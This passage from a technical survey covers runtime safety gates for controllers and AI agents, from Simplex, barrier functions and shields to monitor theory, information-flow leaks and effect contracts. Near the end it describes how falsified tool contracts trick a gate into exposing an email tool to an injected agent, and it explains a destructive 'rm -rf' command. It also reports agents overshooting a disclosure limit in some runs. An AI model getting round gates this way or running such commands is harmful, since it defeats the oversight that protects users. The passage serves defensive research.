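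Black-Box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16s flying towards one another. The baseline controller was a set of neural networks compressed from an existing collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other when the networks flew alone. When a decision module enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet, with much smaller detours. The checks used the same model of the aircraft as the simulation, so the results don't show how well the design works when the model is wrong.

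Black-Box Simplex over-approximates the set of states along a whole plan. If the model is exact, one simulation of the plan is enough. With sensor errors or disturbances, the decision module must compute every state that the plan could reach. In a test with seven robots, this took about two milliseconds. Beforehand, someone must still establish an accurate model, a correct decision module, a safe initial plan and an argument that the end of a plan is safe forever. For the F-16s, the initial plan was to fly in circles that never cross.

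### Predictive safety filters

Black-Box Simplex can only accept or reject a command, whereas a *predictive safety filter* can also adjust it. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents such a filter for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of N commands that keeps every predicted state within the limits and brings the last one into a *terminal safe set*, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. It picks the qualifying sequence whose first command is closest to the request, then executes that command. If the request is safe, the filter executes it unchanged.

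For example, when the wall is 16 m away, the cart is not allowed to accelerate at 2 m/s², but it could accelerate at about 0.87 m/s² for half a second and still stop in time. A predictive filter would send the 0.87 m/s² command, whereas Black-Box Simplex would fall back on its stored plan.

When the search finds no full-length sequence, the filter looks for a shorter one that reaches the terminal set by the time the last successful plan would have reached it. If the model is right, such a sequence must exist, because the rest of that plan is one. Once the system is in the terminal set, the known controller takes over.

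The simple version of the filter assumes the model is perfect within a known set of states and commands, and forbids plans that leave that set. The full version allows for errors in a model learned from data. It surrounds the predicted path with a tube that widens over time and contains the true path with a chosen probability. It then tightens the limits on the predicted path so that the whole tube stays within the original limits. The tube is the over-approximation, and the guarantee is probabilistic because the true path may leave the tube. The terminal set, its controller and a valid bound on the model's error must all be known beforehand.

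That bound is a weak point. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) note that small departures from the assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that steers the system back to states where the original filter works. This problem always has a solution because it penalises violations instead of forbidding them, so the system may break its limits while it recovers.

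### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* avoids planning ahead altogether. It assigns each state x a number h(x), which measures how much safety margin is left, and the system counts as safe while h(x) ≥ 0. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require the margin to change at a rate of at least

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

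where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A system that starts with h ≥ 0 and always meets this condition therefore stays safe.

The filter picks the command closest to the requested one among those that meet the condition. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives it in its common form:

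minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u is the command, u_nom is the request, and α is now a constant. For many systems dh/dt depends linearly on the command, so a computer can solve the problem very quickly.

The cart's distance to the wall, d, would not work as a barrier function. It shrinks at the cart's current speed, which no command can change instantly, so by the time the condition fails it may be too late to brake. A better choice is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop, h = d − v²/10. If the cart accelerates at a, this margin changes at the rate

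dh/dt = −v(1 + a/5)

Under full braking, a is −5 and the margin stays constant, so at least one permitted command always meets the condition. A designer must prove this beforehand. At 10 m/s, accelerating at 2 m/s² shrinks the margin at 14 m/s. With α = 1 per second, the filter permits this only if h is at least 14 m, which means the wall must be at least 24 m away.

With α = 2, a distance of 17 m is enough, although the earlier calculation required more than 17.35 m, because the barrier condition assumes that the filter can correct the command at every instant. If the cart instead holds the command for half a second, it ends up 11.75 m from the wall but needs 12.1 m to stop. Versions of the condition for systems that act in steps limit how much of the margin one step may use. As *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* explains, the most permissive setting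 only requires the next state to stay in the safe set, which is the same test as P(s, a) ⊆ S.

Ames and colleagues chose barrier functions partly to avoid computing every state that a system can reach, but their method still needs a worst-case estimate of how fast the margin could shrink. If the designer assumed the cart's brakes deliver 5 m/s² and they deliver only 4, the margin keeps shrinking even under full braking. When the margin is near zero, no available command meets the condition, so the optimisation problem has no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study such conflicts between safety requirements and the limits of brakes and motors in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. Their tests can certify in advance, for linear systems, that a solution will exist throughout a given region.

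### Computing a safe region

When a model has a finite number of states, a computer can find the safe region without any knowledge of physics. It starts with S₀, all the states outside the unsafe set U, and repeatedly deletes those that offer no safe way on:

Sₖ₊₁ = {s in Sₖ : some action a has P(s, a) ⊆ Sₖ}

The procedure stops when a pass deletes no states. The remaining states form the set S, and the gate permits an action a in a state s of S only if P(s, a) ⊆ S.

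Suppose the office assistant has to replace the key that a web shop uses to access its payment provider. The unsafe state is when the shop can't take payments.

| State | Meaning | Actions and predicted successor sets |
|---|---|---|
| Old | The old key works | wait: {Old}; tested swap: {Old, New}; set the old key to expire: {Expiring} |
| Expiring | The old key will expire within the hour, and nobody can cancel this | wait: {Gap}; activate a new key: {New, Gap} |
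| Gap | The old key has expired, but open connections last a few more minutes | wait: {Down}; activate a new key: {New, Down} |
| New | The new key works | wait: {New} |
| Down | The shop can't take payments (unsafe) | none |

The "tested swap" retires the old key only after the new one has worked. Activating a new key directly may fail or take too long, so at least one of its possible next states is bad.

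The calculation starts with the set {Old, Expiring, Gap, New}. The first pass deletes Gap, because both actions there could lead to Down. It keeps Expiring, because waiting there leads to Gap, which was still in the set. The second pass deletes Expiring, because both actions there could lead to Gap, which is no longer in the set. The third pass deletes nothing, so the safe region is {Old, New}.

The resulting gate lets the assistant wait or carry out the tested swap, but not set the old key to expire. A next-state check would permit the expiry, because the shop can still take payments in the Expiring state. Two steps later, there could be no safe action left to permit.

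On a finite model the calculation always ends, because each pass except the last deletes at least one state. It also finds the largest safe region in the model. If it deletes the system's starting state, no gate can guarantee safety from there, and the operator has to change the tools or the policy.

#### Why the two errors must run in opposite directions

If predictions can't be exact, they must include too many outcomes rather than too few, while the safe region must err on the small side. Adding an outcome to P(s, a) can make the test P(s, a) ⊆ S fail but can never make it pass, so larger predictions produce a smaller region. That region is still safe in reality because P(s, a) contains every true successor.

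Errors in the other direction are dangerous because they can make the gate allow unsafe actions. If the model leaves out the chance that activating a key fails, the calculation keeps Gap and Expiring in the region, and the gate allows the expiry. The same can happen with the cart if the model assumes braking of 5 m/s² when the brakes deliver only 4, because the region then includes states from which the cart can't stop in time. Assuming 4 m/s² when the brakes deliver 5 raises the calculated stopping distance at a speed of 10 m/s from 10 m to 12.5 m. This removes some states from which the cart could have stopped, so the gate may block safe actions.

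A smaller set still has to pass the same test to count as a safe region. Suppose a designer cautiously picks the states in which the cart moves at exactly 10 m/s with more than 100 m of clear track. The cart could stop from any of them. But braking changes its speed and coasting brings it closer to the wall, so it must soon leave the set, and the gate would run out of actions to permit.

### Shielding

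A gate computed in this way is called a *shield*. Researchers in formal verification proposed shields in 2015 to enforce safety rules on a running system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to programs that learn by trying out actions, and so may do damage before they learn to avoid it.

The method treats the problem as a game between the system and its environment. The system chooses actions, and the environment chooses any outcome the model permits. The safe region is the set of states from which the system can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. The shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from, or check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe.

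One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nothing flows out. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. These thresholds follow from the rules and a rough model of the tank, rather than being set by hand. Together, the rules and model gave a game with 602 states.

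Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rules as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. The guarantee ends if the environment does something the model rules out, because the calculation counts that as a win for the system. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model would then create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

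In simulated experiments with robots on a grid, a car, the water tank and an Atari submarine game, the shielded learners broke none of the rules. They performed at least as well as the unshielded ones and often learned faster. Alshiekh and colleagues report computation times for some of the shields, all about two seconds or less. These were small problems, and the models for the grid worlds were exact. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the need for a model as their method's main drawback, but argue that it's unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state. Later researchers have learned such models from logs, but the guarantee is then statistical rather than certain.

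### When can a software agent simply stop?

Much software stays in the same state when an agent stops acting. If a gate blocks a payment, the money remains in the account, and the assistant can wait without making anything worse. Waiting in such a state s has the successor set {s}. If this holds in every state outside U, each of those states has a safe action, so the algorithm deletes nothing. The safe region is then everything outside U, and checking the next state is enough.

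Agent designs often rely on this. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), a supervising component halts the agent when data are missing or conflict. The agent takes no action, briefly explains the problem and hands it to a person. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on testing language models that advise industrial plants, counts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority.

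But waiting is unsafe if something else keeps changing the state. A key about to expire will expire whether or not the agent acts. An agent that pauses for approval while holding a database lock may stop everyone else from using the database.

A half-finished migration is another example. Suppose the assistant is moving a shop's orders to a new database. It has directed new orders there but has not yet copied the old ones when the gate blocks the copy command as risky. Staff now can't see earlier orders, and every new order makes it harder to go back. The gate should have blocked the redirection instead, because after that step it was unsafe to stop.

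Reordering the steps often solves the problem. The assistant could copy and check the old orders first, and redirect new ones only at the end. It could also test a new key before revoking the old one. In either case, it could then stop safely after any step. A database *transaction* is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail, so it leaves no intermediate states. However, it can't normally include a change at an outside payment provider.

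If every order of steps is unsafe at some point, the gate can use the idea behind Black-Box Simplex and require a checked way back before the agent begins. The way back must still work when the agent needs it. A rollback script will fail if it requires a key that the agent has revoked, more disk space than remains, or a command that the gate forbids. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes a gate that verifies, before an agent modifies a file, that a separate, byte-for-byte copy of the original exists. A record that the agent called a backup tool is not enough, since the tool may have failed.

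Harm can also be delayed, and a forecast that ends too early will miss it. In ADMITBench, each plant's profile sets the minimum time for which a simulation must follow an action's consequences, and the model under test can't shorten it. A safe region, by contrast, covers an unlimited future.

Even a gate with a correct safe region may leave the agent unable to finish its task. In the key example, the agent can stay safe by waiting in Old for ever, but it never finishes. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks both that the immediate manoeuvre is safe and that the command leaves the rest of the journey feasible, including the remaining checkpoints and budget. A software gate could also treat states from which the task can't be completed as unsafe, but someone would have to define completion precisely.

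### How far does the analogy go for language models?

The closest match is a language model that directs a physical machine. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large AI models, with a verified controller ready to take over. They warn that such a layer relies on a model of the world that comes partly from fallible perception, so designers shouldn't assume that world model is correct.

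In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) recommend letting the language model adjust goals and limits every few seconds or minutes while a fast, certified controller keeps the machine stable. They treat a false output from the model as a disturbance of limited size. If that limit holds, existing control theory can bound the effect on the machine. But they call the result a design template rather than a theorem and identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

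Software agents often lack a certified inner controller. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes Simplex as relevant to them but hard to apply, because their failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored protocols instead of broken hardware or explicit logic errors. The safety theorem for Black-Box Simplex holds whatever the reason for a bad command, but an agent that often proposes bad actions will often be overruled, which makes it less useful. The bigger obstacle to safety is that someone has to supply a model of the environment and a fallback for every system the agent can touch.

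Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) address the first of these obstacles in their position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They argue that shields require knowledge of how actions affect safety, which the environments of language-model agents do not provide, and that the guarantees of barrier functions weaken when assumptions about the environment fail. They propose three layers of checks, covering the user's intentions and policies, the current surroundings and the physical execution. Each layer provides a probability of safety instead of certainty. The system restricts the plan or hands control to a person when the surroundings no longer match the conditions engineers certified it for.

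The objection to shields is convincing for an agent with an unrestricted shell, but less convincing for one with a few narrow tools. The model of the key replacement needed only five states, and its predictions could be sound if the payment provider documents how keys expire and fail. Researchers have already built gates that enforce formal policies on narrow tools.

Other designs adopt the structure of runtime assurance without claiming its guarantees. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gates the changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure. The gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but approval gives only probabilistic assurance that a change is correct. Misra and colleagues likewise separate the language model from an independent evaluator, as Simplex would, and state that their framework does not inherit the formal guarantees of a verified system.

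## Which rules can a gate enforce?

The policies so far forbid certain states. Other rules restrict the order of actions or require something to happen later, and some of these cannot be enforced by any gate, however well it predicts. To compare rules, we can treat each one as the set of *runs* it permits, where a run is the possibly infinite sequence of actions that take effect. A gate is sound if every run it lets through is permitted, and transparent if it leaves permitted runs unchanged.

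### Safety properties

A rule is a *safety property* if every run that breaks it does so at a definite point, and no later action can undo the violation. Formally, for every forbidden run x, there is a number n such that no permitted run begins with the first n actions of x. Those n actions are a *bad prefix*. The office assistant's daily cap of 1,000 euros is a safety property. If the assistant pays 600 euros and then 500 on the same day, those two payments are a bad prefix, because no later action can bring the day's total down to 1,000 or less.

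A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happen, for example that the assistant answer every supplier's email. Such a rule has no bad prefixes, because the assistant could still reply however long a supplier has been waiting.

Many rules combine a safety property with a liveness property, such as "pay only approved suppliers, and eventually send each of them a receipt". Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in the 1980s that this is true of any rule that each run satisfies or violates on its own. A gate can work on the safety part even if it can't enforce the liveness part.

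Adding a deadline turns a promise into a safety property. If the assistant must answer a supplier within ten actions, a gate can allow nine other actions and then block everything except the answer. A one-hour deadline is also a safety property, since the bad prefix is complete when the hour ends, but no gate can enforce it because blocking actions doesn't stop time from passing.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

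Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyses monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor sees a single run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. The monitor can't see future steps, and the program may stop at any moment, so it can't allow a forbidden beginning on the assumption that later steps will make the run acceptable. Finally, it must reject a forbidden run after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

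Schneider describes such monitors as *security automata*, machines that move between internal states as the program acts. One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. The automaton starts in a state meaning "no file read", in which the program may do anything. Reading a file moves the automaton to a second state, which has no transition for sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it.

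### Monitors that can hold actions back

A monitor can do more if it may edit the program's actions. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can suppress actions, insert them, or do both. An *edit automaton* can do both, so it can hold an action back and release it later.

In one example, customers at a market take apples and pay for them, in either order. The rule is that every customer who takes n apples must pay for n. If a customer pays first, the automaton holds the payment until the customer takes the right number of apples, then releases both actions together. If a customer tries to take apples and does not pay at once, the automaton issues a warning and blocks the customer from taking them.

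The same method works for any rule about single runs if every run eventually ends. The automaton holds back all actions until the run so far complies, then releases them. For endless runs, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti et al., 2005) showed that edit automata can enforce every reasonable rule in a class that includes all safety properties and some liveness properties.

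A monitor loses this extra power if it must deal with each action before it sees the next. Ligatti and colleagues proved that when the program may attempt any sequence of actions, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert actions. The actions so far may break the rule even though the next one would make the run compliant. If the monitor intervenes before seeing that next action, it alters a run that the rule permits.

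Lockstep is the recommended standard for interactive programs, where an action has to return a value before the program can continue. AI agents are programs of this kind. If a gate secretly holds back a payment, it has no genuine receipt to return, and the agent may never take the step that would release the payment.

### Ray's theorem for agents

Ray adapts this theory to agents. In his model, as before, an allowed action can't be undone and a blocked one has no effect outside the agent. His theorem also rests on the following assumptions:

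- On a permitted run, the gate must allow every action as it comes.
- The gate decides from the actions that have taken effect, the proposed action and a fixed list of *predicates*. These are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list, and the gate always receives the correct answers.
- The gate is deterministic, and its memory consists of a finite number of internal states, a fixed number of slots for data such as a name, and counters, which it can keep separately for each recipient.

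By Ray's theorem, a gate of this kind can soundly and transparently enforce a rule that permits at least one run if and only if the rule is a safety property and a machine with the same kind of memory and the same predicates can recognise which finite runs have no bad prefix. If memory is unrestricted, the second condition only requires that some algorithm can recognise these runs when given the correct answers.

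One direction of the proof constructs the gate, which runs the recognising machine alongside the agent and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix. The gate is sound because the run that takes effect never contains a bad prefix. It also never interferes with a permitted run, since such a run contains no bad prefix.

For the other direction, suppose the rule isn't a safety property. Then some forbidden run x has no bad prefix, so every beginning of x is also the beginning of a permitted run. Suppose an agent proposes the actions of x one by one. At each step, the gate has the same information it would have on a permitted run that starts the same way, so to be transparent it must allow the action. It therefore allows all of x, which is forbidden, so it isn't sound, and making the gate choose at random doesn't help.

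The last step is to show that the required recognising machine exists. The gate itself can serve as this machine, because a finite run has no bad prefixes exactly when the gate would allow every action in it.

The proof in Ray's preprint has a gap at the end of the second direction. He defines a gate as sound if it never lets a bad prefix through. But a rule that only requires something to happen eventually has no bad prefixes, so by that definition a gate that allows everything would enforce it. The argument works if soundness requires that the rule permit the whole run, as it does here. Ray's experiments concern other results about fallible judges and do not test this theorem.

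#### A payment that needs a confirmation

Ray's counterexample is the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the assistant proposes its first payment, both of the gate's main options can fail.

If the gate allows the payment, the assistant may keep reading emails forever and never send a confirmation, in which case the money has gone and the run breaks the rule. If the gate blocks the payment, it may alter a permitted run, because the assistant might have sent the confirmation right after paying.

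Replacing the payment doesn't solve the problem. If the gate substitutes a draft, it again alters a run that the rule may have permitted. If it substitutes an equivalent payment, the money is still spent. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but only if the payment can wait.

A company can often replace the rule with an enforceable one. For example, the gate could refuse any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. This new rule is a safety property, because any sequence of actions that ends with a second payment made too early is a bad prefix. It also limits the damage, since at most one payment can be unconfirmed at any time.

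#### Actions the agent never proposes

Even the stricter rule doesn't ensure that the last confirmation arrives. A gate acts only when an agent proposes an action, so it can't make a stopped agent continue. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has received a customer's payment. A monitor can block everything the seller does except delivering the service, but the seller can still fail to deliver by taking no action.

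A gate can keep a list of unfinished duties, as a system called MENTOR does, and an operator can make other permissions depend on that list. But the operator needs another mechanism to guarantee that the duties are performed. For example, the payment service could automatically send a confirmation after every payment. No run could then contain a payment without a confirmation, so the gate could safely allow payments. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about programs that open files or network connections. If a tool first rewrites each program to close them on exit, even a monitor that can only halt programs can enforce the rule that they must be closed by the end.

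### Can software tell whether a rule will ever block anything?

An enforceable rule can still be useless. A typing error might produce a rule that blocks a payment only if the day's total is both above 1,000 euros and below 500. No run could break this rule, so the gate would never block anything. A tool that detects such mistakes before the company relies on the rule would be useful.

Ray proves that no tool can do this for all rules if they may use two unrestricted counters, meaning counters that can go up and down and that the rule can test for zero. The proof uses a *Minsky machine*, a minimal computer with two such counters. Its program has three kinds of instruction:

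- Add one to a counter and go to a given line.
- If a counter is zero, go to one line. Otherwise subtract one and go to another.
- Halt.

These machines are simple, but no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever halts. Ray turns each program into a rule. The rule's memory holds the current line and the two counters, and an action named "tick" carries out one instruction. Reaching the halt line violates the rule. Some run can therefore break the rule if and only if the program halts, so no algorithm can decide for every rule whether some run can break it.

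A gate can still enforce such a rule easily. At each tick, it works out one instruction and blocks the action if the next line is the halt line. No general method can determine whether the gate will ever have to block an action.

#### A class of rules that software can check

The question becomes decidable under tighter restrictions. In the class of rules that Ray defines, counters only go up. Each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number. A rule may keep counters for each recipient, but an action can read and change only those of the recipient it names. A rule may also keep a fixed set of counters for the whole system. If a policy has several parts, each runs independently of the others.

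The class covers many everyday rules:

| Rule | What the gate remembers | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No recipient gets more than a fixed sum per day | A total for each recipient and day | A payment that would take that total over the cap |
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | Whether the user has revoked access | Any message after that |
| Authenticate before access | Who has authenticated | A request for access from anyone else |

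For these rules, Ray proves that the question is in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The computation may still take a very long time in the worst case.

His proof reduces an infinite number of situations to a finite number. Suppose the cap is 1,000 euros per recipient. Once a total has passed 1,000, it can never fall back below it, so the checker can treat every higher total as the single value "over the cap". The checker also needs to examine only one recipient, because payments to one never affect the total of another. If any run can break the cap, a run with payments to a single recipient can break it too. For names and other identifiers, the checker only needs to compare whether two are equal. The number of remaining situations may be enormous, but the checker can explore them one at a time without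 storing them all.

The daily reset doesn't need a counter that goes down, because each day gets a new counter. However, a trusted clock has to supply the date. If the agent could choose the date, it could start a new total at any time.

Refunds show why the restrictions matter. Suppose the company wants to cap payments minus refunds, using one counter for payments and another for refunds. Each counter only goes up, but their difference can rise and fall like an unrestricted counter, and checking whether the two are equal tests whether the difference is zero. Two such pairs are enough to simulate a Minsky machine. A cap on payments alone avoids the problem, but it will block some payments that a net cap would allow.

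### Advice for policy authors

A policy author should first check whether any finite run could prove that the rule was broken. If none could, the rule only requires something to happen eventually, and the author should look for a version that blocks a later action until the required one is done. For example, "always test the backup eventually" could become "do not delete the old backup until a test of the new one has succeeded".

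A rule also depends on facts that the gate has to determine. Software can check whether an address is on an approved list, but deciding whether an email contains personal data often takes judgement. Ray's theorem applies only if the gate always gets the right answer. A rule can also have gaps in how it defines an action. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of sending covers every way the program can send one.

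Several small rules are easier to check than one large one. Schneider shows that monitors running side by side enforce all their rules together, so an author can write and test each rule separately. It helps to write down, for each rule, a run the gate should block and a similar run it should allow. The first reveals a rule that never fires, and the second reveals one that blocks too much.

Real policies can still become hard to follow. *Tether* (2026) tests its policy engine for agents on a policy with 24 rules and many lists of permitted items and exempt file paths. Seven of the rules only protect secrets. To check such a policy, the system uses a language model either to prove that no sequence of actions can violate a stated guarantee or to suggest a sequence that does. The model writes its proof in Lean, a formal language, so a separate program can check every step and reject a faulty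 proof. If the model finds neither a proof nor a valid counterexample, it remains unknown whether the guarantee holds.

### Rules that depend on the path

Some violations consist entirely of permitted steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual preprint without experiments, describes a financial firm that must maintain an information barrier between its advisers and its traders. An advisory agent may read data about a pending deal, and it may also delegate tasks to a trading agent. If it reads the data and then delegates a task, information about the deal can cross the barrier.

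Ordinary access control doesn't prevent this, because it usually grants or refuses each kind of action without regard to what came before. An agent with permission to read a database and to send email can leak the database. Removing either permission would prevent the leak, but would also block much legitimate work.

A gate can enforce the barrier if its state records whether the advisory agent has read deal data. Once the agent has done so, the gate blocks it from delegating to the trading side. The rule is a safety property, and with this fact in the state, it can be expressed as an unsafe set, as in earlier sections. If there are several agents, the gate needs a shared record of all their actions. Otherwise the advisory agent could pass the data to a third agent whose own history shows no reads of deal data.

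*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a memory helps. An agent handled a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Without a gate, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A gate that compared each action with the task's purpose made almost no difference (20 of 60 runs). A gate that added up what the agent had already disclosed prevented every violation and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. A second agent, built on another model, never exceeded the limit even without a gate.

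### Secrecy and the origin of data

The barrier rule forbids a certain order of actions, but the firm's aim is to keep the traders from learning anything about the deal. This kind of secrecy can't be judged from a single run because, as Schneider explains, whether information flows from x to y in one run depends on what y would have been in other runs where x was different.

In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to reveal which slots are free, but not why the others are taken. The assistant offers ten o'clock in a run where one busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and eleven in a run where that slot is a confidential job interview. Both times are free in both runs, so each offer is acceptable on its own. But the choice between them depends on private information, and a recipient who understood the pattern could learn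 about the interview.

Their rule therefore compares pairs of runs. For any two runs t and t′,

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the task and other non-sensitive inputs, hi(t) is the private information, and D picks out the part of hi(t) that the user has agreed to share. obs(t) is what the agent discloses, and α keeps only the aspects that matter to the policy, such as which slots the agent offers. If two runs differ only in information that the agent may not share, it must disclose the same thing in both.

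A gate that examines one run at a time can't enforce this rule exactly. Every run is consistent with itself, so no single run breaks the rule. A gate that never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, so it misses every violation. The theorem holds however capable the gate is, even if it uses a language model as its judge.

Pandey and colleagues illustrated this by testing nine language models on ten versions of the calendar example, three times each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in the leaking runs. The ninth blocked an action in 3 of 30 cases, compared with 1 of 30 in a harmless control. When the models saw both runs together, eight recognised the leak every time and one in 17 of 30 cases. But an agent that picks among free slots at random will make different offers even without a leak, so repeated comparisons of its runs can give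 only statistical evidence.

#### Tracking where data came from

The usual substitute is a stricter rule that applies to single runs. The system labels each piece of data with its origin and copies the label to everything it computes from that data. The gate then blocks any call that would send data labeled "confidential" to an outsider. This rule is a safety property because the forbidden call completes a bad prefix.

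The number of false blocks depends on how widely the labels spread. Suppose the assistant reads a contract with a confidential price and then writes an email that mentions only the delivery date. If the system labels everything written after the assistant read the contract, the gate blocks the email, although it reveals nothing about the price. If the system labels only data copied or calculated from the price, the email can go out. But this narrower tracking misses the calendar leak, where the private fact influences what the assistant offers without being copied into the offer. According to Pandey and colleagues, a gate that also tracked such influence would have to reject nearly every disclosure made after an agent reads private information.

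*CaMeL*, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a well-known design based on tracking. It separates the control of the agent's actions from the data the agent reads, and tracks both through the task using capabilities, which are permissions attached to data. Pandey and colleagues compared six designs, including CaMeL, from their published descriptions, without running the code. They credit CaMeL with detecting five of their eight kinds of violation. They credit Fides and SAFEFLOW with detecting seven, though with some false alarms for one of these, the explicit flow of labelled data. All six designs miss the calendar leak. Because CaMeL also examines one run at a time, the theorem implies that it must either miss every leak of this kind or block some harmless runs.

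A company can avoid this choice by changing what the agent sees. In the calendar example, a separate step could write the proposal from a list of free and busy slots, without seeing why each slot is busy. The proposal then can't depend on the interview. This takes an extra run of the model, and the assistant can no longer use the private details for legitimate purposes, such as recognizing that a routine meeting would be easy to move.

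## How can the effects of a software action be bounded before it runs?

An enforceable rule protects nothing if the gate misjudges what the next action will do. For a payment, a sound prediction may take a single addition. For a shell command it can be much harder, as this line from a clean-up script shows:

`rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`

The program `rm` deletes files. The option `-r` makes it delete folders and everything inside them, and `-f` stops it from asking for confirmation. `BUILD_DIR` is a variable, a name that stands for a piece of text, and the shell inserts that text before `rm` starts. The star stands for every entry in the folder except hidden ones.

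If the value is `/srv/shop/build`, the command empties a folder of files that the web shop's developers can regenerate. If the variable is empty, only `/*` remains, which the shell expands into a list of the entries in the root directory, the top of the file system, such as `/etc` and `/home`. The command then deletes programs, settings, production files and the contents of any attached backup drive, as far as the account's permissions allow. Common versions of `rm` refuse to delete the root directory itself, but this safeguard doesn't cover the folders inside it. In 2015, a mistake of this kind in the Linux version of Steam, a games platform, deleted users' files.

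### Why no analysis is exact for every program

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever delete a production file. This follows from *Rice's theorem* (1953). By this theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can check every program for that property and always finish with the right answer.

No tool can always predict whether a script will delete the production files. For any program p that only calculates and never touches a file, someone could write a script that runs p and deletes the production files once p finishes. The script deletes them if and only if p finishes, so a tool that could always predict the deletion could also predict whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

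A sound gate therefore can't avoid every false alarm. An analysis that always finishes and never misses an effect must sometimes report effects that cannot occur, because otherwise it would be exact.

Strictly, the theorem applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real server has a finite number of states, but far too many for an analysis to check them all. The theorem also applies only to methods that must handle every program, so the developers of a single payment tool may well be able to list all its effects.

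### Effect contracts for fixed tools

Effects are easiest to bound when an agent has a fixed set of tools. An *effect contract* declares everything that a tool call may read or change. For the office assistant's payment tool, the contract might state that a successful payment raises today's total by the amount plus a fee of at most 2 euros, and that a failed payment leaves the total unchanged. If the total is 850 euros and the assistant proposes to pay 100, the gate can calculate, without seeing the tool's code, that the new total will be either 850 or between 950 and 952 euros. If a tool has no contract, the gate cannot bound its effects, so a sound gate must refuse the call, as the LeanGuard gate does with tools it cannot model.

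This works only if the contracts are true. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026), a June preprint by two independent researchers, examines what an attacker can achieve by falsifying them. It studies a gate from the researchers' earlier work, which acts before the agent proposes anything. For each tool, the gate reads a contract that lists the facts the tool needs, the facts it establishes, its risk level and the permission it requires. The gate then finds the lowest-cost sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal and shows the agent only the next tool in that sequence, so the agent can't call any other tool even if it obeys every instruction an attacker plants.

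Suppose the user wants a summary of an email. The gate hides the email-sending tool because sending email doesn't help produce a summary. An attacker who can edit contracts, perhaps through a third-party plug-in, can't expose the tool just by relabelling it as low-risk, because it still doesn't contribute to the goal. But the attacker can also rewrite the contract to state that the tool has no requirements and produces the summary. Calling the tool once then becomes the best-scoring route to the goal, so the gate shows it to the agent. Raising the gate's penalty for risky tools didn't prevent this at any of the eight settings tested.

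Iyer and Babu also falsified the parts of a contract separately. Falsifying the needs and effects together exposed the dangerous tool every time. Falsifying only the risk level or only the permission exposed it in 25% of cases, because either can matter only when the tool is already on the route to the goal.

#### ContractGuard

Their defence, ContractGuard, compares each contract with a signed reference copy that the attacker is assumed unable to alter. It makes three checks:

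1. If a contract lacks a trusted signature, ContractGuard substitutes the reference copy. If there is no reference copy, it removes the tool.
2. If the signature is trusted, ContractGuard restores any needs, effects, risk level or permission that differs from the reference copy.
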